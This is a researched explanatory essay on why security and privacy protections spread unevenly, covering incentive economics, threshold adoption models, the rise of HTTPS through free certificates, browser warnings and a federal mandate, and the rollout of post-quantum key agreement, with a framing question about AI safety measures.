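# How Security and Privacy Protections Spread, and Whether AI Safety Measures Can Spread the Same Way

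## Why good protection often fails to spread by itself

Security and privacy technologies spread very unevenly. Encryption now covers most of the web, and more than a billion people send encrypted messages from their phones, mostly without having chosen to. Encrypted email is older than either but is still used mainly by specialists. Most domain names still lack the digital signatures that let a computer check it has the right internet address for a name, though these have existed for about two decades. Technical quality explains little of this. Since about 2001, researchers in the economics of information security have tried to explain it by studying what a protection costs, what it is worth, and to whom. AI developers and governments now face the same problem with content labels, misuse filters and audits, which may spread because somebody finds them worth paying for, or only because a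 law requires them.

### What counts as adoption

A protective property is a technical feature that lowers the chance or the size of harm, such as encryption, a second check at login, or a filter that stops an AI model from helping with an attack. Adoption is the share of actual use that the protection covers. For the same technology in the same year, that share can vary widely depending on whether it is measured by page loads, sites, accounts, messages or networks.

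HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, is a good example. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file used to verify the site's identity. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) compares fewer than 300,000 certificates with 40 million registered names in .com alone. Even if every certificate had belonged to a .com site, under 1% of those names would have had one. But merchants and banks had already deployed HTTPS widely, so it would have looked like a success if measured by online card payments.

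Ten years later, counts usually measured traffic. New America's *Case Study #1*, a think tank's history of web encryption, reports that HTTPS protected 13% of web traffic in 2014 and over half by the end of 2016. Traffic concentrates on a few large services, so a handful of companies can change that share substantially while most small sites stay as they were. Some counts don't measure use at all. For example, a tally of companies that *offer* a second login check includes a company whose customers nearly all leave it off.

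### Harm that falls on someone else

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as weak technology does. His first example was cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, but if spending alone determined fraud, American banks would have suffered more. Anderson attributed the difference to liability, the rule that decides who pays when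 harm occurs.

A court or a legislature can move liability from a customer to a bank, but harm to strangers is harder to deal with. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and Anderson took an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from joining an attack on Amazon or Microsoft, because the owner considers only the private benefit of the purchase. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks from which the attack traffic comes. The operators could then press their customers to install defences, or supply the software as part of the subscription.

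Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compared insecure machines to air pollution. They also described how the value of partial adoption depends on the kind of threat. If each family in a medieval town guards one stretch of wall, whether the town survives a siege depends on the laziest family. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort adds up. Where security works like the wall, covering 90% of a system may provide far less than 90% of the safety, and adding participants makes security worse. People are also tempted to free-ride, as when parents skip a vaccination because other people's children have had it.

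### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

Even buyers who are willing to pay for security have to be able to recognise it. Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars to software. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who expects even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

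Software buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, and as Anderson and Moore point out, often the vendor does not know how secure the product is either. A company that spends money on careful code therefore struggles to charge for it. Shipping early and repairing later also makes sense in markets where the leading product tends to stay in the lead, and customers reward new features they can see.

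Independent experts could certify the good products, but Anderson was sceptical because of who pays them. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor hires the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. None of the half-dozen or so disputed evaluations he had worked on satisfied him, though disputed evaluations are the most likely to look bad. Anderson and Moore report better evidence from the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of the sites certified by one large vendor. Dubious sites had more to gain from certification than honest ones did. These problems don't rule out certification in general. Under an older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself, so it had no motive to be lenient.

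### Waiting for others to move first

Many protections have a network effect: the value of adopting them rises with the number of others who have adopted. Signed email is worth little if nobody checks signatures. Ozment and Schechter modelled the consequence by comparing each user's cost with a benefit that grows with the fraction of users already on board. A straight-line version is enough to see how it works. An operator adopts when

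s + n·x ≥ c

where s is the private benefit the operator gets even if alone, n is the extra benefit when everyone has adopted, x is the share already adopting, and c is the cost.

Suppose a protection costs each operator c = 10, in any currency. It is worth s = 4 to an operator who adopts it alone, and that benefit rises in proportion to adoption, by up to n = 12. With no adopters, the benefit of 4 is less than the cost, so nobody adopts. At 40% adoption the benefit is 8.8, still below the cost. At 50% it reaches 10, and beyond that everyone else has reason to adopt. With full adoption every operator would be better off, getting 16 for a cost of 10, but adoption stays at zero. If the same protection cost 4, the first operator would break even alone, each later one would gain more, and adoption would start even with no existing adopters.

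Real operators differ, so some adopt early. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and the merchants complied. But Ozment and Schechter found that this partial mandate had not pushed the rest of the web past its tipping point. In the example, forcing 30% of operators to adopt raises the benefit for everyone else to only 7.6, still below the cost of 10, so nobody else adopts. If the cost also falls to 7, the threshold drops to 25%, and the same rule leads everyone to adopt.

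The problem is worse for protocols that prove who sent a message. Suppose Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message from Alice. He usually can't tell whether someone forged it or Alice doesn't sign her mail. Accepting unsigned mail defeats the purpose of checking, but rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who has not adopted the protocol. If that isolation carries a penalty that starts at 6 and shrinks in proportion as others join, the threshold in the example rises from one half to two thirds.

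SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote server securely, largely avoided these problems. People mostly used it to reach servers inside their own organisation, so an organisation got nearly the full benefit even if no one else switched. The new command also worked much like the old one, and administrators could order the change. Anderson and Moore say IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, succeeded in the same way. Ozment and Schechter were more guarded. They noted that firms used IPsec to connect staff to the office network, but that this did not help it spread elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, because a protocol can be used on many company networks and still protect little of the internet's general traffic.

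Thaler and Aboba (2008) reached a similar view in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board that drew on case studies of successful and failed protocols. They found that early success depended most on meeting a real need and giving early adopters some benefit even if the rest of the internet did not change. Good technical design had "minimal impact on initial success".

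Not all economists agree that good standards get stuck this way. Ozment and Schechter assume that operators react only to what others have already done. In an earlier model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, similar firms that understand one another's interests look ahead and all switch to the better standard. Inertia arises in that model when firms have incomplete information. The model probably fits five browser makers in a standards meeting, but it is a poor description of several million website owners.

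### Effort that users refuse

For ordinary users, the main burden of protection is the attention it takes. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sound economic decision. His best-known example is the standard advice to inspect web addresses to avoid phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into typing their password. He valued the time of the roughly 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each was worth $2.6 billion in total, and a minute a day for a year was worth $15.9 billion. He estimated annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million. Spending a minute a day on the advice would therefore cost over 250 times what it could save, even if it ended phishing completely.

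The advice is still not worth following when victims' time is counted as well as their money. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year, while reading addresses takes 365 minutes. More generally, if an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up, a defence has to take less than about one second a day to save users time overall. American banks also generally refunded stolen money, so users themselves saved even less by following the advice.

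Herley acknowledges that data on how often attacks succeed are scarce, and he tells readers not to take his paper as encouragement to ignore advice. Two further objections seem fair. The $60 million loss occurred while some people were already being careful, and it would presumably grow if they all stopped. He also dismisses browser warnings about bad certificates because phishing sites almost never trigger them, but by his own account attackers avoid certificates rather than risk the warning, which suggests that the warnings constrain them. Still, a 250-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error, so his conclusion about inspecting addresses every day probably holds.

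Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people would use a login code sent by text message when real money was at stake. They gave 150 paid online workers a simulated bank account worth up to $5. Each participant was told the chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk the code would remove (50% or 90%). A script then emptied accounts at random at those odds. After valuing login time at each person's estimated wage, the study found that more than half of the participants made the choice with the higher expected payoff, and that they did so more often when the risk was higher. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice when they played again under different conditions.

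So users respond to costs and risks, if imperfectly, but outside the laboratory nobody tells them the odds. Both papers also assess a decision only by its effects on the person who makes it. Even perfectly rational users would still refuse to spend Varian's $1, because the benefit would go to other people.

### Four levers

Each of these obstacles suggests a way around it, and the remedies fall under four headings: usability, defaults, gatekeepers and law.

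Making a protection easier to use lowers c, because c includes effort as well as money. A tool that installs a certificate automatically therefore helps even where certificates were already cheap.

A default is what happens if the user or operator does nothing, while an opt-in protection stays off until someone turns it on. Changing a default moves the work from millions of people to one engineering team, which directly addresses the burden on users that Herley calculated. In 2006, browsers by default tried the insecure version of a site first, even when the site offered HTTPS.

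A gatekeeper is a firm, such as a browser or phone maker, that can impose conditions on others because they must go through its product. Visa and Mastercard acted as gatekeepers to online payment. A gatekeeper can put those who don't adopt a protection at a disadvantage, or it can move so many users at once that adoption passes the threshold beyond which the protection spreads by itself. It often does this by changing a default, which makes it hard to tell whether the gatekeeper's power or the default itself caused the adoption.

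Law can promote a protection through mandates or liability. A mandate is a legal duty to provide or use a protection. In the example, a fine of 6 for staying out has the same effect on the decision as a subsidy of 6 for joining. Ozment and Schechter point out that some operators lose by adopting even when society gains, so a government must either fund their costs or face their resistance. Liability leaves the choice of protection to the party that will pay for failure, which helps when regulators do not know which protection works best, provided that someone can trace the harm.

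Knowing what can increase adoption isn't enough to predict how much it will increase. Ozment and Schechter expected software subsidies, a mandate for US government agencies and bundling with other technologies to bring wide adoption of DNSSEC, the signature system for domain names, among those who would benefit, though they didn't say how quickly. According to NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet software, only about 6% of the million most popular domains had a complete chain of signatures in June 2022. Nobody had measured s, n or c beforehand, so the model was equally consistent with optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

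### A list of ingredients to test

A more historical approach is to look at protections that did spread and ask what they had in common. The Open Technology Institute, part of New America, did this in New America's *Getting Internet Companies to Do the Right Thing* (2017). The institute built timelines for three practices: encrypting web traffic by default, offering two-factor authentication (a second check at login), and publishing transparency reports on government demands for user data. Each timeline runs from the point where no company followed the practice to the point where nearly all the major ones did. New America's *Key Lessons* names nine common ingredients:

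- a big crisis, which in all three cases involved China
- a large company willing to go first, each time Google
- a second crisis or a run of small ones, such as Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance
- years of pressure from privacy advocates
- a "sweetener", meaning some way in which the practice serves the company's own goals
- public scorecards that set companies competing
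- politicians and regulators who use publicity
- technical standards
- technical interventions, such as Firesheep, a tool that made hijacking unencrypted accounts trivially easy, or Let's Encrypt, which made certificates far easier and cheaper to get

Many of these ingredients fit the threshold model. A crisis or a scorecard raises the private benefit of acting, and Let's Encrypt cut the cost. But the study can't show that the ingredients caused the spread, because all three practices succeeded. Crises, standards and determined advocates may be just as common among protections that failed to spread. New America also acknowledges that its encryption timeline leaves out a rival explanation, which is that technical progress had removed the noticeable delay encryption used to cause. The list leaves out legal duties, so the study doesn't estimate what a mandate would add.

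The institute was not neutral either. It discloses that Google is among its funders, it has ties to one of the scorecard projects it credits, and it had helped write a model format for transparency reports. These connections are a reason to treat its list as a hypothesis. They don't make the list wrong, and advocates who took part in these campaigns knew details that outsiders would miss.

Thaler and Aboba's memo offers a useful alternative to New America's account because it also draws on failures and gives most weight to whether the people who must deploy a protection are the ones who benefit from it. The two accounts make different predictions about a protection that has had its crisis, standards and advocates, but whose benefits go mainly to other people or arrive only once others have joined. Such a protection should spread if New America's ingredients are enough, but stall if Thaler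 and Aboba are right. Encrypted email stayed rare despite open standards, devoted advocates and the Snowden disclosures, as Thaler and Aboba's account would predict.

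## Web encryption: from a minority of pages to nearly all

In 2015, between 30% and 45% of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser came over HTTPS. By around 2020 the share had reached 95–99%, and it has barely moved since. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from Google's count of navigations, or visits to a new page. The increase required changes to millions of separately run sites, made by their operators or by someone else on their behalf. Several campaigns pushed operators to switch at about the same time, using free certificates, browser warnings and, for US government sites, a formal requirement.

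### What HTTPS protects

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone who controls a network along the way, such as the owner of a café's wifi, an internet provider or a government, can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection so that outsiders can't read or change the traffic, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the right server (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, compares HTTPS to a shop where bystanders can't look into your basket or switch a price tag before you pay.

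Encryption would be useless if the machine at the other end belonged to the attacker, so browsers check the server's certificate, which ties an encryption key to a domain name. A company or non-profit called a certificate authority signs the certificate after the website's operator has shown control of that domain. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust and warn users about certificates from anyone else. The system therefore depends on every authority on the list to issue certificates correctly. For example, attackers intercepted web users' traffic with certificates that one authority, DigiNotar, had wrongly issued.

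HTTPS also leaves a lot unprotected. The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard* (2015), the US government's policy, notes that outsiders can still see which domain a user visits, and that encryption doesn't protect a server that someone has already hacked. A certificate also doesn't show that a site's operator is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it because they control that name.

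### Why it stayed with payments and logins

Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994 to protect payments and passwords, and the internet's standards body published a specification in 2000. For years afterwards, most sites that used HTTPS did so for those two purposes, since their owners would lose money or customers if someone stole card numbers. The owner of a recipe site had almost no reason to use it, because the harm from snooping fell on visitors, who didn't know it was happening.

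The owner would also have had to pay for a certificate. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) found that the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year in 2015 for a certificate covering one domain. Their prices ranged from $69 to $399, although browsers treated the cheapest and most expensive certificates identically. Installing a certificate often took an administrator over an hour, and the work had to be repeated each time it expired. A 2013 study found that 13% of certificates were on servers so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site, and operators let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them. A lapsed certificate triggers a browser warning, so an owner who adopted HTTPS and forgot to renew could end up worse off than one who had never adopted it.

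Price can't have been the whole problem, because most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015 even though cheap certificates were available. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) gives a price range of $5 to $1,000 a year, and one authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011.

Most people with a website rent space from a hosting company, which decides whether to offer HTTPS. Aertsen points out that hosts could reserve it for their more profitable packages. Hosts could also cite a technical obstacle. They often run many sites from one internet address, and the extension that lets a server choose the right certificate for each site never worked in Internet Explorer on Windows XP. Microsoft ended support for XP in April 2014, so this obstacle was fading as the campaigns for HTTPS began.

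Large sites had a different difficulty. Modern pages load images, scripts and advertisements from other companies' servers, and browsers block many insecure parts of a secure page. Felt and colleagues counted 262 requests to 41 origins on the *Washington Post*'s home page. A newspaper that wanted to switch to HTTPS had to wait for its advertising suppliers or drop them, which is a network effect of the kind Ozment and Schechter modelled. It did not have to wait for its visitors, since all major browsers had supported HTTPS for years.

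The underlying cause was that websites used plain HTTP unless their operators acted. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes HTTPS as "an option, not a default," because each operator had to learn that it existed, decide it was worth having, get a certificate and configure the server. Browsers showed visitors to plain HTTP sites no sign that anything was wrong.

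### Search rankings and free certificates

In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results. Google (2014) described this as "only a very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of searches, but said it might strengthen the signal later. Sites compete for search traffic, so a higher ranking rewards owners for adopting a protection that mainly helps visitors. An effect this small can't have persuaded many owners to switch by itself. The prospect of a stronger signal may have mattered more, especially to companies that employ people to improve their search rankings.

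Let's Encrypt instead made encryption easier for websites to adopt. This certificate authority, run by a non-profit, opened to the public on December 3, 2015. A program on the website's server asks it for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone in control of the site could complete, such as placing a particular code at a particular address on the site. It then checks the code and issues the certificate, which the program can install and later renew without anyone at either end having to do anything. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate, since few would put up with renewing by hand every quarter.

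Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt could be free only because it was automatic, since human checks on millions of certificates would have cost too much. Automation also attracted hosting companies, which could now switch on HTTPS for all their customers at once, including many who had made no decision about encryption. Aertsen attributes 68% of Let's Encrypt's first-year growth to hosting companies. By 2019, around 200 of them had built in support for it, and about 27% of the publicly reachable names with Let's Encrypt certificates were on the network of a single hosting group.

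Not every site that gets a certificate uses it. Manousis and colleagues checked early adopters in 2016 and found that only about half of the active domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate served it to visitors.

### A duty with a deadline

In June 2015 the White House ordered all public federal websites to use HTTPS exclusively by December 31, 2016. New sites had to comply from launch. Agencies also had to turn on HSTS, which tells browsers to refuse unencrypted connections to a site in future. A public dashboard tracked their progress, and the Department of Homeland Security sent reports to agencies' chief information security officers.

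*Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a technology team inside the government, measured the result on roughly 1,000 main federal domains. Over 18 months, the share with HTTPS rose from about 30% to about 75%, and the share with HSTS rose from 2% to 43%. Much of the HSTS increase came in December 2016, just before the deadline. Route Fifty's *Nearly one-third of federal websites haven't converted to HTTPS* (2017) reports that 31% of the roughly 1,200 domains on the dashboard had missed the deadline.

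18F asked whether this would have happened anyway and concluded that the policy was essential. Its main evidence is that HTTPS support among the million most popular sites in October 2016 was about where the government's had started. A single measurement is weak evidence about a trend, but Felt and colleagues measured the top million repeatedly and found that HTTPS support rose from 30% to 40% in the ten months to February 2017. At that pace it would gain 18 points in 18 months, compared with 45 points for the federal domains. Some of the gap probably isn't due to the order, because agencies have technical staff that most small sites lack. 18F's conclusion also isn't fully independent, since its parent agency had helped carry out the order. The HSTS figures are harder to explain without the order, because HSTS use in the top million rose only from 1% to 3% in the same ten months.

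The government then made the requirement harder to overlook. Browsers have a built-in list of sites that they will contact only over HTTPS, and *Automatic HTTPS* (2017) announced that the government would automatically add newly issued executive-branch domains to it. If an official sets up a new site under one of those domains and forgets encryption, the site won't load in a modern browser.

### Chrome's warnings

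In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted (HTTP) pages. In July 2018, Chrome began showing "Not secure" in the address bar for every HTTP page. Google (2018) had confirmed the date five months earlier, and the general plan had been public for nearly two years. The label informs visitors, but much of its effect comes from embarrassing site owners, who have time to encrypt their pages before it appears.

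According to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018), the encrypted share of Chrome traffic on Android rose from 42% to 76% between the first announcement and July 2018. The number of top-100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83. It had already reached 81 in February, before the general label appeared, so the label had little effect on the biggest sites once it was in place, though the prospect of it could have led some of them to switch earlier.

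After about 2020 the label stopped producing visible gains. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why it was weak. People overlook small passive warnings. Many insecure connections end before the label can appear, because the HTTP address immediately forwards the visitor to an HTTPS page. The label also appears only after the browser has connected, by which time an attacker may have interfered.

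So Google went beyond labelling insecure pages. From 2022, Chrome users could turn on a setting that tries HTTPS first and asks permission before falling back to an insecure connection. Because users had to opt in, the setting was never likely to reach many people. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million users of Mozilla's Firefox had ever enabled the browser's similar mode, and about a third of them had turned it off again.

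Before changing the default, Google tested the warning on a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Chrome kept the number down by not repeating the warning for insecure sites a person visits regularly. It also didn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are hard to get because thousands of households use the same address. The test shows that the warnings were infrequent enough to be tolerable, but the published results don't include how many users clicked through them or whether they prevented any attacks.

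Earlier in 2026, Google turned the prompt on for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. By October 21, 2026, it had turned the prompt on for everyone. Users can still click past it or disable it.

This sequence depended on many pages having already moved to HTTPS. If Chrome had asked permission for every insecure page in 2015, it would have interrupted most browsing, and people would have learned to ignore the question or changed browser. Once only a few percent of pages were insecure, Chrome could be strict. Each rise in adoption made a harsher warning practical, and each harsher warning gave the remaining sites more reason to leave HTTP. In terms of the threshold model, Google was adding a penalty for holdouts that grew as their numbers shrank.

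### Page loads and sites give different answers

Chrome's 95–99% is a share of navigations, which a few large sites dominate. Felt and colleagues collected several other measures for February 2017:

| What they counted | Share with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| Time spent on pages, same group | 76% |
| The 100 most popular sites | 87% |
| The 10,000 most popular sites | 60% |
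| The million most popular sites | 40% |
| The same million, sending visitors to HTTPS by default | 10% |
| Servers found by scanning the whole internet | 10% |

Even page loads are an imperfect measure, because the encrypted share depends on how people navigate as well as which sites they visit. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is secure. Bob uses the back button and reloads Google between results, which raises his secure share to about 50%.

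The gap between popular and obscure sites lasted well into the period of rapid growth. In August 2017, Mirian and colleagues found HTTPS on 60% of the top 10,000 sites and 45% of the rest of the top million. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Millions of websites using HTTP may be labelled "Not Secure"* (2018) cites a June 2018 survey in which 35% of the top ten million sites used HTTPS by default, at a time when up to 78% of Chrome traffic was encrypted. By then an ordinary user was fairly well protected, even though most sites had not switched.

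Mozilla's 2025 paper is a useful check on Google's figures because Mozilla is a competitor. Kerschbaumer and colleagues analysed a month of page loads from over 140 million Firefox users. About 90% began as HTTPS, and the browser or the site upgraded another 1.7%. Connections to local devices made up 5.5%, which leaves 2.4% as ordinary insecure browsing. Chrome's figures are similar when they exclude private addresses, with HTTPS covering nearly 97% of navigations on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. An older Firefox series was just over 80% for 2024, but Mozilla says its method undercounts HTTPS. These figures don't measure the strength of the encryption, which is a separate issue now that browsers are adopting methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

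HTTPS use also varies widely between countries. Firefox users in Denmark loaded 98% of pages over HTTPS, compared with 55% in Myanmar and 51% in Sudan. Such gaps can close, as they did in South Korea, where the typical Firefox user loaded about a third of pages over HTTPS in 2017 and the national figure was 91% by 2025, though the two studies counted slightly differently.

### Which push did the work

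The causes of HTTPS's spread can't be cleanly separated because they overlapped in time. In Firefox's figures, the HTTPS share doubled between 2016 and 2019. During those years, Let's Encrypt was growing, Google's ranking signal was in force, federal agencies were converting, Chrome was stepping up its labels, and browsers were restricting new features to secure pages. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of these causes and decline to choose between them. All private sites faced the same browsers and could get the same free certificates, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

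But these pushes didn't affect every part of the web equally, which helps separate their effects. The best evidence that price and defaults mattered comes from comparing hosting companies. In 2017, Mirian and colleagues found HTTPS on 81% of the less popular sites that used Cloudflare, which turned it on automatically for free. The figure was 24% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS or left it out of its cheapest package. Google's ranking signal and Chrome's warnings applied to both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Owners who care about security may have preferred Cloudflare, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 57 percentage points.

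The same study suggests that automation has little effect unless it is complete. Let's Encrypt's companion tool, Certbot, made set-up far easier on some kinds of server software than on others, yet a site's software was almost no help in predicting whether it had HTTPS. Even when a tool is easy to use, an operator still has to decide to run it. Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 largest hosts of less popular sites had moved all their customers to HTTPS, coverage of those sites would have risen from 40% to 69%.

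Free certificates explain much less of the rise in encrypted page loads. ISRG (2019), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reported that the encrypted share of page loads grew from 39% to over 80% in the service's first four years. In 2019 about 35% of the top-million sites with HTTPS used Let's Encrypt certificates, but these secured only 3.6% of the encrypted connections made by Firefox's test users. If connections track page loads even roughly, Let's Encrypt directly accounts for around 3 percentage points of the roughly 40-point rise. It may have contributed more indirectly, by pushing others to offer free certificates. On the other hand, some of its users saved money but gained no new protection. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously had HTTPS from another authority.

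Most of the rise in page loads must have come from large sites, which could always afford certificates. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the wish to use browser features that work only over HTTPS. They were engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cisco who were promoting HTTPS, and they didn't test this explanation. The timing is at least consistent with it, since most top-100 sites had switched before Chrome labelled all HTTP pages "not secure". If they are right, browser makers got large sites to switch by reserving features for HTTPS as well as by threatening to label HTTP pages.

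The Snowden disclosures, which began in June 2013, only partly fit the timing of web encryption's spread. The two teams that created Let's Encrypt had each started work in 2012 and joined forces in May 2013. A year after the disclosures began, under 30% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS. The disclosures probably did strengthen the case for encryption inside large companies, and Aertsen gives mass surveillance as the reason the problem matters. But they can't have been sufficient, because encrypted email had the same publicity and did not become widely used.

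The federal order has the clearest effect and the smallest reach. The Office of Management and Budget hoped it would speed adoption across the internet, but the roughly 1,000 domains it covered can't have directly raised the global figures much, and nobody seems to have measured whether private operators followed the government's example. The order does show that a requirement with a deadline and public monitoring can achieve a lot in 18 months when one authority is in charge of everyone who must comply.

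The evidence suggests that small sites adopted HTTPS mainly because it became free and automatic. For the large sites that account for most page loads, the most likely causes are the companies' own interests and pressure from browsers, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

### One company's decision

An unsigned commentary by TinyFish argues that the change was possible only because power was so concentrated. It is a weak source but states the argument clearly. Chrome had roughly 54% of the browser market while Google was phasing in the labels, and Google also ran the search engine that rewarded compliance. The commentary contrasts this with the security of internet routing, where no single firm stands between the networks and their users. It overstates the concentration, since the founders of Let's Encrypt came from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the University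 of Michigan and Cisco, and Firefox introduced its own warnings. Still, only Google could have shown a label to more than half the world's web users by updating one product.

Site owners had no say in this and could not appeal. Google's interests happened to match those of users. Aas and colleagues list customer profiling and ad insertion by internet providers among the threats that HTTPS blocks, and Google, which depends on advertising revenue, has its own reasons to stop other firms from doing either. A protection that cost Google advertising revenue would be a harder test of whether gatekeepers can be relied on.

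A worldwide default also affects some countries more than others. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were secure in the United States but 36% in Japan, so a label on every HTTP page would have marked almost two thirds of the pages these users opened in Japan. The same concern applies today to countries such as Sudan and Myanmar. Google's figures for Chrome 141 are a median and a 95th percentile across the whole test group, so people in a country with few Chrome users could see far more warnings without affecting either number.

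Requiring encryption also harms old sites, many of which have no active maintainer to install a certificate. Kerschbaumer and colleagues argue that browsers should never block these sites, because valuable material would be lost. They suggest allowing HTTP for sites created before a fixed date and requiring a certificate for anything newer. But browsers have no reliable way to tell how old a site is, and compiling a list of old sites could mean collecting records of what people visit.

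## Post-quantum encryption: fast in browsers, slow on servers

Nearly all page loads now use HTTPS, but a large quantum computer could break part of the cryptography behind it. Internet companies have been adding replacements for that part since 2022. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites, offers something close to an experiment on how such an upgrade spreads. A visit to a customer's site can involve two connections that both need the upgrade, one from the browser to Cloudflare and another from Cloudflare to the customer's own server, called the origin. A few firms could switch it on for the browser's connection, but the origin connection also depends on thousands of separate server operators.

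### What a quantum computer would break

A browser and a server with no earlier contact have to agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. Most use a form of Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works like this with small numbers. Both sides start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The server secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power 3, and the server raises 10 to the power 7. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 14, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper who saw 10 and 17 would have to work out which powers of 5 produced them. This is easy with small numbers, but ordinary computers have not been able to do it with numbers as large as those in real use.

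In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do this quickly. It would break X25519, the variant of Diffie–Hellman that protected almost all web traffic until recently, and RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It doesn't threaten the ciphers that encrypt the page once both sides have a key.

No existing quantum computer is nearly powerful enough to break a standard RSA key. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes a 2024 survey in which well over half the experts saw at least a roughly even chance that one would do so within 15 years. In June 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney lowered the estimate of how many qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) this would take from about 20 million to under a million.

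The browser also checks the site's certificate to confirm whom it has agreed a key with. A quantum computer could forge the signatures on today's certificates, but this would only deceive people who connect after such a computer exists. Upgrading key agreement is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it years later.

### The browser's connection

The upgrade for key agreement is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST finalised in August 2024. Its security depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. Browsers usually combine it with X25519, so the key stays secret as long as either one remains unbroken. Either end of a connection can add ML-KEM independently, because the connection falls back to the old method if the other end lacks it.

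Cloudflare turned on an early version of post-quantum encryption for nearly all its customers' sites in October 2022, but browsers had to support it too. In early 2024, *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) found it on nearly 2% of connections that used the latest version of the protocol, and over 99% of those post-quantum connections came from Chrome. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers that March. Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktops followed in November, and Apple began rolling it out in its autumn 2025 releases. By October 2025, it protected just over half of the traffic to Cloudflare that came from people rather than bots. Cloudflare's latest figure is 73% of human connections (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Users only had to install routine updates, and site owners didn't have to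 do anything.

### The connection to the origin

Origins have moved much more slowly:

| Date | Human traffic to Cloudflare using the upgrade | Customers' origin servers supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | under 3% | about 0.5% |
| October 2025 | just over 50% | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | about 71% | about 11% |
| Late September 2026 | about 70% | about 15% |

The August figures are from Ristic's *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare's public dashboard. The rest are from Cloudflare's own reports, with the two September figures cited through GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

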